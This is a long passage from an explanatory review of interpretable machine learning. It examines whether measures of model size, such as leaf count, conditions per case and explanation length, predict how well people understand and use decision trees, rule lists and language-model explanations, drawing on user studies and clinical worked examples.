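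The same doubt applies to the 2024 study by Liedeker and colleagues, in which people found explanations of credit-risk predictions more understandable with two or three features than with one. The researchers conclude that medium complexity is a "sweet spot". They also asked participants whether each prediction was accurate and report a similar pattern, although explanations of every length concerned the same 12 borrowers. So mentioning more features seems to have made people more willing to believe the same predictions. The neural network was wrong about a third of the time, and the study did not test whether longer explanations helped people notice its errors.

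### Longer answers from language models

This problem is larger with language models. Nobody can read the whole model, so most users judge an answer by the explanation that comes with it, and the developer or user can have the model make that explanation any length.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answer was correct. In the experiments on length, 179 people each saw 40 questions. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one (24 to 34 words), and some with only a statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]".

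People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident in answers with long explanations. But the explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated a correct answer as more likely to be right than an incorrect one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with none, compared with 50% for random guessing. The evidence favoured there being no real difference between the two. The probabilities that the models assigned to their own answers, which participants couldn't see, were higher for the correct answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

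The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old. The researchers deliberately included questions that these models often got wrong. A newer model would make fewer mistakes on the same questions, so trusting it would do less harm, but fewer mistakes would not make readers better at spotting the ones that remain.

Length may not always have this effect. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the length of an assistant's answers did not predict how much it persuaded people once the analysis controlled for how warm and personal the answers were. But the personalised answers were only 21 words longer, so the study didn't test large differences in length.

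Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, measured whether people noticed errors. They gave 24 professionals 15 critical-thinking questions with answers from GPT-5, and planted a mistake in seven of the answers. The estimated chance of catching a mistake was 25% with short answers, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. Medium length again appears to work best, this time for performance. But each question came with an answer of only one length, so there were only two or three faulty answers per length on average, and the mistakes in the medium answers may have been easier to see.

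Explanations that people like can also improve their performance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Those who also saw explanations written by a language model got 72.5% right, compared with 48.5% for people who saw only the system's answers. They also gave the highest ratings for understanding, clarity and trust. The researchers could tell that ratings and performance agreed here only because they had measured both.

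### What acceptance is worth

A defender of larger models can reply that acceptance matters in its own right, because a model that doctors refuse to use helps no patient. Suppose that doctors at the clinic make the wrong decision for 10 patients in 100 when they decide alone. If they used a small tree for every patient, they would make 5 mistakes, and with a larger, less accurate tree they would make 7. If they consult the small tree for only a fifth of their patients, the total falls from 10 to 9. If they consult the larger tree for four-fifths, it falls to 7.6, so the less accurate tree prevents more mistakes because doctors use it more often.

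This is a strong argument, but the studies of preference provide only part of the evidence it needs. The rheumatologist said which trees were better, and the online workers said which rules they believed. Neither study tracked what people used at work.

Accepting a model's advice also does harm when the advice is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that explanations made people rely more on an AI system's predictions without making their decisions more accurate on average. Their reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as their reliance on right ones. A high rate of acceptance therefore isn't enough for a hospital, which also needs its doctors to reject bad advice.

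It may be possible to convince doctors without making the model larger. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe a method by Dragan Gamberger and Nada Lavrač that keeps a short rule and lists "supporting factors" beside it, which are other features that are unusually common or rare among the patients in question. The clinic could keep its rule that patients with low oxygen need admission, and add that most of these patients also breathe fast and are over 65. A doctor would still check only one condition. Medical experts found that supporting factors made rules more plausible.

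### Choosing a measure for the purpose

The right measure depends on what people will do with the model.

| Purpose | What to measure |
|---|---|
| A nurse applies the model by hand | Mistakes and time on new cases |
| An auditor checks the model for faults | The share of known faults found |
| A doctor uses its predictions as advice | The doctor's final decisions, separately for right and wrong predictions |
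| A researcher wants to learn about a disease | What the researcher can explain or predict afterwards without the model |
| A hospital wants its staff to adopt the model | Whether staff choose it and keep using it |

Ratings of understandability are a poor substitute for any of these, though they can show what annoys or confuses people. Preference is a reasonable way to choose between models that people use equally well. In *How Simple Can It Get?*, people understood four versions of a financial rule almost perfectly, so the researchers also asked which one they would rather use in practice. Finance professionals most often chose a "directional" version (57% of the time), while AI researchers chose versions based on points (72%). AI researchers who relied on their own taste would probably have given the finance professionals a format they didn't want.

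## Which size counts: the whole model, one path or one explanation

The purpose also determines which parts of a model to count. A nurse who applies a decision tree to one patient reads a single path, whereas an auditor has to read every path. Researchers often count leaves in both cases, although two trees with the same number of leaves can take very different amounts of work to read.

### Two trees with eight leaves

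Suppose the clinic is choosing between two trees with eight leaves each. One is balanced, with three questions for every patient. The other is a chain, where each question splits off a single leaf, so its leaves are at depths 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 7.

If equal numbers of patients reach each leaf of the chain, the nurse asks 35/8 = 4.375 questions on average, but patients rarely spread out so evenly. If 90% of them stop at the first leaf and the rest are split evenly among the other seven, the average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 34/7, or about 1.39.

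| | Balanced tree | Chain |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves | 8 | 8 |
| Longest path | 3 | 7 |
| Average questions, patients spread evenly over the leaves | 3 | 4.375 |
| Average questions, 90% of patients at the first leaf | 3 | 1.39 |

An algorithm with a fixed penalty per leaf would rate the two trees as equally simple, but a nurse with the second group of patients would finish much sooner using the chain.

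But the average doesn't show how many questions some patients need. Those who get past the first question in the chain need almost five on average, and they may well be the ones with unusual illnesses. The tired doctor who answers 98% of questions correctly has an 87% chance of reaching the chain's deepest leaves without a mistake, compared with 94% in the balanced tree.

The operation count that Slack and colleagues used also measures the work behind one prediction. Lage and colleagues found that some kinds of complexity slowed people down more than others.

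### Questions that a tree has to repeat

A tree can also have many leaves because its format keeps branches separate, so a question that matters in two branches has to appear in both. Freitas illustrated this with two models that predict a disease from features such as age, smoking and a blood test. The tree has six leaves and repeats a test that appears only once in the rule set, which has three rules. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the two models make different predictions for an old non-smoker with a positive blood test, so some of the difference in size may come from what the models predict and not from how they are written.

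The same thing happens when the models make identical predictions. Suppose the clinic starts admitting patients who have low oxygen and are confused, and also patients who are 65 or older and breathe fast. A rule set for this policy needs two rules with two conditions each, plus a default. A tree that starts with oxygen needs the questions about age and breathing twice, once for patients with normal oxygen and once for patients with low oxygen who are not confused. It has seven leaves, and no smaller tree makes the same predictions. If the clinic adds a third rule about two more features, a tree built the same way has 15 leaves, and with a fourth such rule it has 31.

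Yet no patient needs more than four questions in the seven-leaf tree, and the rule set also has four conditions. The repetition makes more work for an auditor, who has to read every branch and notice that two are the same, but not for a nurse with one patient. Decision tables can repeat conditions even more than trees, but participants in the experiment by Huysmans and colleagues did best with tables.

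### Conditions evaluated per case

In *Improving the Interpretability of Classification Rules Discovered by an Ant Colony Algorithm*, Otero and Freitas (2016) proposed a measure called prediction-explanation size, which takes account of how people use a model. It is the average number of conditions that the model evaluates to classify each case in a test set.

In a rule list, the count includes the earlier rules that did not apply, because they are part of the reason for the prediction. If every rule has three conditions and the second rule makes the prediction, the count is six.

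When several rules in a rule set apply and the model uses only the best one, only that rule's conditions count. If all the matching rules vote, the conditions of all of them count.

The differences can be large. Three models made the same prediction for one patient with a skin disease, but the rule list needed ten conditions, the rule set with voting needed twelve, and the rule set that used only its best matching rule needed three. Across 32 datasets, this last type had the smallest count on 29 and the best average rank for accuracy. On a credit dataset, it needed 2.7 conditions per case, while a rule list from a related algorithm needed 13.7 and the longest model needed 235.

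These figures don't quite measure the work of applying a model by hand. Someone with a printed rule set has to check every rule to see which apply, then look up which of those is best. The figure of three conditions describes what a person reads after a computer has chosen the rule. For rule lists the measure can be too high, because a reader can reject a rule with three conditions as soon as one of them fails.

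The three conditions may also be an incomplete reason, because another patient could meet all three and match a better rule that predicts a different disease.

Like leaf count, this measure can give a good score to a model with no conditions. The lowest figure in the comparison was 0.40 conditions per case, from the program JRip on data about chest surgery. A list with any rules checks at least one condition for every case. Most of the models JRip learned from these data must therefore have had no rules and made the same prediction for everybody.

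### Counting each feature once

A path can include several questions about one feature. In the clinic's five-leaf tree, the path for a teenager with normal oxygen has three questions: whether oxygen is below 92%, whether the patient is 65 or older, and whether the patient is under 20. A doctor would summarise this as "under 20, with normal oxygen", because a patient who is under 20 can't be 65 or older.

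*Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules* (Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, 2022) therefore counts the different features on a path and calls this number the explanation size. The teenager's path has a depth of three and an explanation size of two. For a whole tree, the paper uses either the largest value over all leaves or the average weighted by how many cases reach each leaf.

Their example is a pair of trees for diagnosing faults in electric drives, with the same size and similar accuracy. In both trees, the leaf that covers the most cases (about 11,500) predicts the same class. In the tree from CART, a standard learning program, the path to that leaf sets limits on three features. In the other tree, the path only requires one feature to be between –0.01 and 0.03.

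To get trees of the second kind, Souza and colleagues changed how the algorithm chooses its questions. CART measures how mixed a group is by its Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of each outcome's squared share. Doctors admitted 30% of the clinic's patients, so the impurity of the whole group is 1 − 0.3² − 0.7² = 0.42. CART picks the question that leaves the lowest average impurity. The new algorithm multiplies that average by a factor below 1 if the path already contains a question about the same feature.

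Suppose the factor is 0.97. Another question about age that leaves an impurity of 0.300 then counts as 0.291, so it is chosen over a question about temperature that leaves 0.295. The split is slightly less pure, but the tree doesn't need a new feature.

Asking about the same few features again and again could make paths very long. Souza and colleagues proved that this needn't get out of hand. If a tree has to classify all n of its training cases correctly, there is always one that has the smallest possible maximum explanation size and whose longest path is at most

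2 × (the shortest possible maximum depth) + log₂ n.

This guarantee is loose for small problems. With 100 patients and a best possible depth of four, it allows a depth of 14. The algorithm they used in practice has a weaker guarantee, and in the experiments they limited every tree to a depth of six.

They compared it with CART on 20 datasets, with the factor set to 0.97:

| Average over 20 datasets | New algorithm | CART |
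|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on new cases | 82.3% | 82.2% |
| Features behind a prediction, on average | 2.93 | 3.97 |
| Features behind a prediction, at most | 4.69 | 5.19 |

So predictions needed about one fewer feature, and average accuracy stayed the same. The biggest improvement was on credit card default data, where the average number of features fell from 4.29 to 1.45 and accuracy hardly changed. But accuracy differed by over one percentage point on seven datasets, with CART more accurate on four and the new algorithm on three.

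Souza and colleagues did not test whether people find these trees easier to understand. One range for age is probably easier to understand than separate limits on age and temperature. But a nurse who works through the tree still has to answer both questions about age, so the trees may be easier only for people who read the explanation afterwards.

### Conditions that make no difference

Some of the features on a path may have no effect on the prediction. In the clinic's original four-leaf tree, a 70-year-old with normal oxygen and fast breathing follows a path to "admit" with three conditions: oxygen of at least 92%, an age of at least 65, and 30 or more breaths a minute. But the tree also admits everyone with oxygen below 92%, so it would admit this patient at any oxygen level. Age and breathing rate are therefore enough to explain the prediction.

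The path for a 70-year-old with normal oxygen who breathes slowly has the same fault, because the tree's prediction would be to send that patient home whatever their age. So two of the four paths in this very small tree contain a condition that the prediction doesn't need.

Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) define redundant paths exactly in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*. A set of conditions from a path is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any condition would make it insufficient. A path is redundant if it contains more conditions than an irreducible set within it. A program can find such a set by testing each condition in turn and removing it if the remaining ones still rule out every leaf with a different prediction. This takes negligible time for a decision tree.

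A path can include unnecessary tests even when the tree is as small as possible. One example is a tree for tic-tac-toe, built by an algorithm that searches for the best small tree. One path tests five squares, but two of them are sufficient because the prediction is the same for all eight combinations of the other three.

A path can be longer than the reason for its decision by any amount. Suppose the nurse uses the eight-leaf chain to ask about seven danger signs in turn, admits a patient at the first "yes", and sends home anyone with none of the signs. A patient with only the seventh sign is admitted after seven questions, but that sign alone is enough reason to admit them. With 50 danger signs, the path to the last one would have 50 conditions, and the reason would still have one. The nurse can't skip the earlier questions, because she doesn't know which sign the patient has until the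 last answer.

Redundancy is common in trees that programs learn from real data. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, found that most paths were redundant for a significant number of datasets. In some trees, redundant paths covered as much as 98% of all possible combinations of feature values. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, measured the share of conditions that could be removed. The average for a dataset reached about 60% for trees limited to a depth of six or eight, and about 50% for rule lists from CN2. These figures are for the worst datasets, and on many others at least some cases had no redundant conditions. They also examined a published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease, in which at least ten of the 19 conditions on one path are unnecessary.

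Marques-Silva and Ignatiev conclude that decision trees are not comprehensible, meaning that people can't find a sufficient and irreducible reason just by reading the tree. That is a much stricter requirement than applying the tree without mistakes, and they support their conclusion with logic and worked examples, not tests of readers. Many doctors could probably spot the unnecessary condition in the clinic's tree, but very few would find all ten in a path of 19.

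It is also unclear whether doctors would want the shorter reason. Izza and colleagues suggest that unnecessary conditions may distract a physician from the symptoms that matter. But the rheumatology specialist complained that the trees gave too little information, and might have objected to losing ten more findings. A condition that does not affect the program's prediction can still matter to the diagnosis.

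A prediction can also have more than one irreducible reason. A 70-year-old with low oxygen and fast breathing qualifies for admission because of oxygen alone, and also because of age and breathing rate together. The tree shows only the oxygen reason. A doctor would probably want to know both, since the patient would still need admission if the oxygen reading turned out to be wrong.

An irreducible reason is not always short either. When the chain sends a patient home, the reason must include all seven "no" answers. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) accept that such reasons may be too long for people, and allow shorter ones that hold with high probability. If each danger sign occurs independently in 1% of patients, a patient without the first five has a 98% chance of being sent home by the tree. Whether a 2%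 risk of a wrong explanation is acceptable depends on what the clinic uses the explanation for.

### A direct test of leaf count

All these measures come from reasoning about how people read a model. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) tested several of them on people in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* Their experiment is the most direct test of whether a decision tree's size is a good proxy for its comprehensibility.

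They used the six tasks and the animal data from their earlier survey design. The 69 participants were researchers, staff and students from an institute in Slovenia and a university in Croatia. Fifty-two answered all 98 questions: 26 students, 19 experts in data mining and seven other computing specialists. The others did only the first task. Everybody saw the same trees, so the researchers could compare each person's results on different trees.

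The main set of 11 trees had 3 to 10 leaves, and a few special trees for the "discover" task had up to 11. The researchers varied the number of leaves and the branching factor, which is the number of answers to each question in the tree (two, three or four). They also varied what they call question depth, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer a survey question. In the clinic's tree, classifying a patient with low oxygen has a question depth of one, however large the rest of the tree is.

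| Task | Questions | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 30 | 97.6% | 17.8 s |
| Explain | 18 | 87.7% | 27.3 s |
| Validate | 23 | 96.0% | 15.9 s |
| Discover | 8 | 72.8% | 25.9 s |

Question depth had the strongest effect. For the "classify" task, the researchers made 18 comparisons in which only question depth changed. People were significantly slower with the deeper question in 13 of them, and rated it significantly harder in 16. More leaves also made people slower, but not when the answer was near the top of the tree. One would expect this if people read only the path they need.

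Question depth had a smaller advantage over the number of leaves in the "validate" and "discover" tasks, although the effect of leaves in "discover" was not statistically significant. These tasks require people to look at more of the tree. To find out what is unusual about a few mammals, for example, a person has to scan most of the branches. An auditor's work is more like these tasks than like classifying one animal, so leaf count is probably a better measure for auditors than for nurses.

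None of the properties had a clear effect on accuracy. People made almost no mistakes when classifying, whatever the tree looked like. In the other three tasks, they got fewer answers right as question depth increased, but the differences were not statistically significant. As in the experiments by Lage and colleagues, the evidence that larger models slowed people down was clearer than the evidence that they caused mistakes.

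Experience made a bigger difference to accuracy. Experts got 96% of the "explain" questions right and students 83%. On the "discover" questions, experts got 89% right and students 64%. Negated statements were also harder to check than positive ones, and this effect was larger than that of question depth, leaves or branching.

### Ratings of the whole tree

The results differed when participants rated how comprehensible a whole tree was. Piltaver and colleagues correlated the average ratings of the 11 trees with several measures of size. A correlation of 1 would mean that a measure perfectly predicted how difficult people found each tree.

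| Measure | Correlation with rated difficulty |
|---|---|
| Number of leaves | 0.97 |
| Branching factors added up along every path | 0.90 |
| Number of nodes | 0.88 |
| Depths of all leaves added up | 0.74 |
| Longest path | 0.57 |
| Branching factor | 0.17 |

The researchers designed two of these measures themselves, the sum of leaf depths and the sum of branching factors, to take account of question depth. Neither did better than counting leaves. The correlation for the sum of branching factors rose to 0.94 when they weighted each leaf by its share of the cases. With only 11 trees, correlations as close as 0.97 and 0.90 could easily differ by chance. But the longest path was clearly a poor guide, and its correlation is too weak to be statistically significant with so few trees.

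Direct comparisons gave similar results. On a scale from –3 to 3, participants preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by an average of 1.92, and over 90% of them found the smaller tree more comprehensible. When both trees had nine leaves but one was twice as deep, the average preference was only 0.15. Many participants had a strong preference between a tree with two answers per question and a shallower one with three, but they split evenly over which was better.

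Presentation could matter as much as size. Participants preferred a diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, a larger margin than for four leaves over ten. They preferred meaningful names for the features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54.

So leaf count predicted people's opinions of a tree extremely well, but question depth better predicted how quickly they could use it. The rating scale may have contributed to this, because to call a tree very easy to comprehend, participants had to agree that they could remember it easily and explain it to somebody without looking at it. Both depend on the whole tree, and a nurse with the diagram in front of her doesn't need to do either.

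### What the test leaves open

These results are good evidence that leaf count ranks small trees roughly in order of comprehensibility, at least for people with some training in computing. Piltaver and colleagues warn against applying the results to much larger trees. On average, participants didn't rate any of the 11 trees as difficult.

The subject also favoured small trees, because participants already knew facts such as that birds have feathers and had nothing to learn from a larger tree's extra branches. A specialist choosing between two trees for rheumatic diseases might care more about which findings each tree includes.

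The most important limitation is how the researchers made the small trees. They made the larger ones by changing the pruning settings, but pruning the basic tree further gave results that they considered unnatural and likely to bias the survey. They therefore built the small trees separately, from a reduced set of features chosen so that each leaf would hold a natural group of animals. In their 2014 survey design, Piltaver and colleagues described such trees as "more natural and comprehensible" than the pruned versions.

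That was a sensible way to isolate the effect of size, but it meant participants never saw the small trees that heavy pruning would have produced. The rheumatology specialist also called pruned trees "unnatural". The experiment shows that people prefer a well-designed tree with four leaves to one with ten. They may like a four-leaf tree much less if an algorithm made it by pruning a ten-leaf one.

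## Whether the content matters more than the size

Two decision trees with four leaves each can differ greatly in how much sense they make. If people react mainly to what a model contains, an algorithm that minimises leaves optimises the wrong property. The best-known attempt to compare content with size comes from dementia screening.

### A healthy patient who does not know the date

Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, wanted a simple method that ordinary doctors could use to detect dementia early. They used records from an American registry of Alzheimer's patients, which gave each person's age, sex, years of education and answers to two short cognitive tests. In these tests the patient gives today's date, for example, and repeats a name and address, then recalls them a few minutes later. Doctors normally add up the errors and compare the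 total with a threshold. Every learning program the researchers tried was more accurate than this method.

A program called FOCL produced this rule list:

- IF the patient has more than 5 years of education AND does not know the date AND does not know the name of a nearby street, THEN the patient is normal.
- ELSE IF the patient needed more than 2 repetitions to recite the address AND is over 86, THEN the patient is normal.
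- ELSE IF the patient has more than 9 years of education AND made fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address, THEN the patient is normal.
- ELSE the patient is impaired.

This model is small, with three rules and seven conditions. But four of the conditions are used as signs of health when they are reasons to suspect dementia: not knowing the date, not knowing the street, needing many repetitions and being very old.

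FOCL, like CN2, adds conditions to a rule one at a time. It chooses the third condition using only the patients who met the first two, and in a group that small a coincidence can look like a pattern. Several conditions may also separate the remaining patients equally well, and then the program has no medical basis for choosing among them.

A preference for small models can still leave many to choose from. Pazzani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a powerful computer searched for every decision tree that fitted a set of 20 records. It found more than 25,000 trees, of which an average of 20 had five or fewer questions. The size of those 20 trees is almost no help in predicting which one a doctor would find sensible.

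### Telling the program which way a feature points

Pazzani and colleagues changed FOCL so that a user could declare the expected direction of each feature's effect, which is called a monotonicity constraint. For example, if risk is constrained to rise with age, raising a patient's age while keeping everything else the same must never lower the predicted risk.

The modified program considers only conditions such as "fewer than 2 mistakes" when describing normal patients, and only conditions such as "more than 4 mistakes" when describing impaired patients. In a rule list with two outcomes, checking each condition separately is enough to guarantee that a worse test result never changes the prediction from impaired to normal, because it can only make a "normal" rule stop applying or an "impaired" rule start applying. Decision trees are harder because every question sends some patients each way,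 so the program has to compare the predictions in different branches.

The clinic's five-leaf tree admits patients under 20 with normal oxygen but sends home those aged 20 to 64, because of two teenagers in the data. A constraint that predicted risk never decreases with age would rule out the extra leaf and leave the four-leaf tree, just as pruning would.

FOCL also has a shortening step, which keeps only the rules and conditions that improve accuracy. The table gives averages for the dementia data.

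| Version of FOCL | Conditions | Conditions pointing the wrong way | Accuracy on new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shortened, no constraints | 18.63 | 12.13 | 86.0% |
| Shortened, no constraints | 4.65 | 2.13 | 90.6% |
| Shortened, with constraints | 4.30 | 0 | 90.7% |

This table partly supports the case for small models. Shortening the lists removed ten of the twelve wrong-way conditions without using any medical knowledge, and it improved the predictions. But almost half of the remaining conditions still pointed the wrong way. The constraints then removed all of those without reducing accuracy, but they shortened the lists only slightly, so a measure of size would barely reflect the improvement.

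Measuring accuracy would not reveal the problem either. Pazzani and colleagues also ran FOCL with every constraint reversed, so that the program had to treat old age and wrong answers as signs of health. It still classified 88.1% of patients correctly, compared with 86.7% for C4.5 without constraints. Somebody who looked only at size and accuracy could therefore choose a model that contradicts medical knowledge.

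A model can satisfy the constraints and still not be sensible. One of the constrained lists ends with the rule that anybody with more than 17 years of education is normal. More education is associated with a lower risk of impairment, so the direction is right, but the rule would classify someone with that much education as normal even if they got every question wrong.

### Two neurologists and 32 rule lists

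To find out whether the constraints mattered to doctors, the researchers drew 16 random sets of 200 patients and learned two rule lists from each, one with constraints and one without. They printed the 32 lists on separate sheets and gave them to two neurologists in random order. For each list, the neurologists answered "How willing would you be to follow the decision rule" in screening patients, on a scale from 0 to 10.

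One neurologist had worked with the project for about a year and knew that it was about comprehensible rules. The other had no connection with it and didn't know its aims.

| | Neurologist in the project | Outside neurologist |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating without constraints | 3.25 | 0.25 |
| Average rating with constraints | 5.56 | 2.38 |
| Correlation of willingness with wrong-way conditions | 0.433 | 0.623 |
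| Correlation with number of conditions | 0.208 | 0.020 |
| Correlation with number of rules | 0.278 | 0.011 |

Both raters preferred the constrained lists, and each preference was statistically significant. The number of wrong-way conditions in a list predicted their ratings better than either measure of size did. None of the four correlations with size is significant, because with 32 lists a correlation has to reach about 0.35. Pazzani and colleagues print all the correlations without plus or minus signs. More wrong-way conditions must have meant lower ratings, but it isn't clear whether the neurologist in the project slightly preferred shorter lists or longer ones.

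This study is weak evidence against size as a measure, because size had little chance to affect the ratings. FOCL had shortened every list, and the average sizes of the two kinds were within 10% of each other. If most of the lists had four or five conditions, length could not have explained much of the variation in ratings, whatever the neurologists thought of long rules. The study shows that content matters among short lists, but not how a neurologist would compare a sensible list of 50 conditions with a slightly odd one of five.

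The ratings also measure acceptance. A neurologist who rejects the rule about the date still understands it, just as a doctor would understand a tree that uses only fever. The outside neurologist gave even the constrained lists an average of 2.38 out of 10, so removing the contradictions was far from enough to make that doctor want to use them.

A follow-up, *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), added a second set of records, on the risk of intellectual disability. Rules with constraints were again at least as accurate as rules without them, and experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules. The result therefore doesn't depend on one dataset, but the evidence still concerns experts' willingness to use the rules, not how well they perform with them.

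### Hard and soft constraints

The constraints in FOCL were hard, meaning the program could never use a condition that went against the expected direction, however strong the evidence for it. Pazzani and colleagues planned a softer version that would prefer conditions in the expected direction but accept one that violated the constraints if no other was informative enough.

Suppose the clinic's program is dividing the 80 patients with normal oxygen, a group with an entropy of 0.61. The best permitted question lowers the average entropy to 0.58, and a question that points the wrong way lowers it to 0.50. Under a hard constraint, the program uses the permitted question or stops. Under a soft constraint that requires a permitted question to reduce entropy by at least 0.05, the permitted question fails because it reduces entropy by only 0.03, so the program adds the wrong-way question to the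 tree.

Hard constraints suit features whose direction of effect is not in serious doubt. They work badly when both high and low values are dangerous, as with body temperature and blood pressure. Age is also a problem if the clinic treats babies, who are at greater risk from chest infections than older children.

Researchers still use the method. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a case study on prostate cancer, asked clinicians which features should always move the prediction in the same direction, then built their answers into the model's training. It looked for violations in partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes as one feature changes. The average can rise steadily while the prediction falls for some patients, so these plots could miss a violation that affects only a small group.

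Once experts have stated the directions, a program can count violations as quickly as it counts leaves, so the number of violations is also a proxy for comprehensibility. It was a better proxy than size for these two neurologists, but researchers have tested it on readers far less often.

### Asking people which features they understand

A feature can affect a decision in the expected direction without the reader understanding the feature. A loan applicant rejected for low income knows what that means, but "low character" is an equally short explanation and much less useful. *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a questionnaire on which people rate how well they understand a single feature. The questionnaire has eight questions for numerical features and nine for categorical ones, covering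 both how the feature is measured and how it relates to the outcome.

*Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which people rated how understandable features were in two datasets, one on customers leaving a phone company and one on the physical signs of smoking. They rated hearing in the left ear as the least understandable feature in the smoking data. Although hearing is familiar, few people know the units in which the records express it.

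The pilot then used the ratings to choose features. A program picked the ten most informative features, and the pilot kept the five that people understood best. Using these instead of the five most informative features changed the accuracy of decision trees and random forests (collections of many trees that vote) by between −1.5 and +0.2 percentage points. The ratings came from only 54 people, and no users tested the results.

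The user test followed in September 2026, in Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues' *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*. They collected about 30 ratings per feature and trained new random forests on the same two datasets. For smoking, the five most informative features were height, gender, haemoglobin, serum creatinine and GTP, a liver enzyme. Selecting features for understandability as well as informativeness replaced creatinine and GTP with age and weight.

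Participants read sentences that gave a prediction, the features that supported it and any that counted against it, but they never saw the forests themselves. Every forest used five features, so both kinds of explanation had the same number of parts and their content could be compared fairly. 59 people rated explanations one at a time on a scale from 10 to 50. Another 60 saw two explanations of the same prediction and chose the one they understood better.

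| | Phone customers | Smoking |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the most informative features | 75.35% | 75.40% |
| Accuracy when understandability also counted | 75.25% | 75.54% |
| Advantage of understandable features in separate ratings | 1.03 points | 0.08 points |
| Times people chose the explanation with understandable features | 185 of 300 | 200 of 300 |

(The accuracy figures average the results for the two possible outcomes, so that the more common one doesn't dominate.)

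The separate ratings showed no significant difference on either dataset, but when people chose directly between the two versions, they clearly favoured the one with understandable features. Rossberg and colleagues think the direct choice is the more sensitive test, which is plausible, since some people gave much higher ratings than others regardless of the explanation. But a forced choice doesn't show how strong a preference is. Somebody who finds one sentence slightly clearer counts as much as somebody who can't follow the other one at all. Two or three of the five features were the same in both versions, so many of the differences were probably slight.

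The researchers acknowledge that they measured people's own sense of understanding and recommend testing actual comprehension next, which matters because a familiar word can make people feel that they understand more than they do. "Height" is clearer than "GTP", but its link to smoking isn't obvious. Presumably height helps predict smoking because men are taller on average and smoke more. A person could prefer the explanation that mentions height and still have no idea why the forest uses it.

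### When more information makes a decision faster

Content can also reverse the usual effect of size, so that a longer description takes less time to deal with. Slack and colleagues used the number of operations as a proxy because more steps should take longer, and many theories of human decision-making share that assumption. Glöckner and Betsch (2012) tested it in *Decisions beyond boundaries* by adding information to decision problems and taking information away. They found that decision time depended on coherence rather than the amount of information. People decided faster when added information made the whole set more coherent, and more slowly when removing information made the rest less coherent.

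Suppose a doctor knows that a patient has normal oxygen but is breathing fast. The first sign favours sending the patient home and the second favours admission, so the doctor hesitates. Then a nurse reports that the patient is confused and has low blood pressure. The doctor now has four findings, but three of them favour admission, so the decision is easier. If the nurse had reported confusion and normal blood pressure, the findings would have been split two against two, and the doctor would probably have taken longer than with the original pair.

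Glöckner and Betsch explain this with a network in which each finding supports or opposes each option. Activation passes back and forth between findings and options until one option is clearly the most active. This takes more rounds when the findings conflict. The number of findings has much less effect, because the network processes them all at once.

In *Intuitive and deliberate decisions*, Forst and Glöckner (2026) tested this account against theories based on counting steps. They had 128 people choose between two stocks in 60 problems. Four experts gave each stock a plus or a minus, and participants could see how often each expert had been right. The network model fitted most participants best, in both the group told to decide quickly and the group told to reflect. People took longer when the experts' opinions were less coherent, and the amount of information can't explain this because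 there were always four experts.

This could be one reason physicians liked long tables of evidence from naive Bayes and students preferred larger models of labour contracts. This explanation applies to people who weigh evidence and form their own judgement. A nurse who follows a decision tree, however, has to answer its questions in order, and the questions take the same time to read whether or not the answers agree.

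Coherence can also be false, as when one fact appears under two names and naive Bayes counts it twice.

### Concepts with and without names

Introducing new concepts also changes a model's content. Researchers in inductive logic programming, in which programs learn rules about the relations between things, call this predicate invention. Ute Schmid, Stephen Muggleton and colleagues tested its effect on readers in *How Does Predicate Invention Affect Human Comprehensibility?* (2017) and *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018).

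A good concept can make a program much shorter. Suppose a program has to define "great-grandparent" given only who is whose mother or father. Each of the three generations back can be a mother or a father, so the program needs eight rules with three conditions each, or 24 conditions in total. If it first invents the concept "parent", it needs only one rule with three conditions and two definitions with one condition each, or five in total.

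However, the program labels the concept it invents with an arbitrary symbol such as "p1" instead of the word "parent", so readers have to work out what the symbol stands for. The experiments indicated that comprehension depended both on how complex a program was and on whether it contained such anonymous symbols. An invented concept can therefore shorten a program while adding a difficulty that a count of conditions wouldn't measure.

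In another experiment, people could not work out a relational rule from examples, but applied it correctly once they saw the definition a program had learned. Muggleton and colleagues take this as evidence that a learned model can teach people something they would not have found by themselves.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lage and colleagues, whose participants were slower when a rule set used named concepts. But the names in that study were invented, so they were closer to "p1" than to "parent". "Parent" also replaces a great deal of repetition, whereas a name that replaces one short phrase saves much less reading. Finally, Lage and colleagues found an effect on time but not on accuracy, and Muggleton's definition of comprehensibility counts correct answers.

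Familiar concepts have limits too. The rheumatology specialist was only slightly more satisfied with rules built from familiar symptom combinations. A designer can therefore test an invented concept by showing it to experts and asking them to name it. If they can't, the concept probably makes the model harder to understand, no matter how many conditions it removes.

### When the expert is wrong

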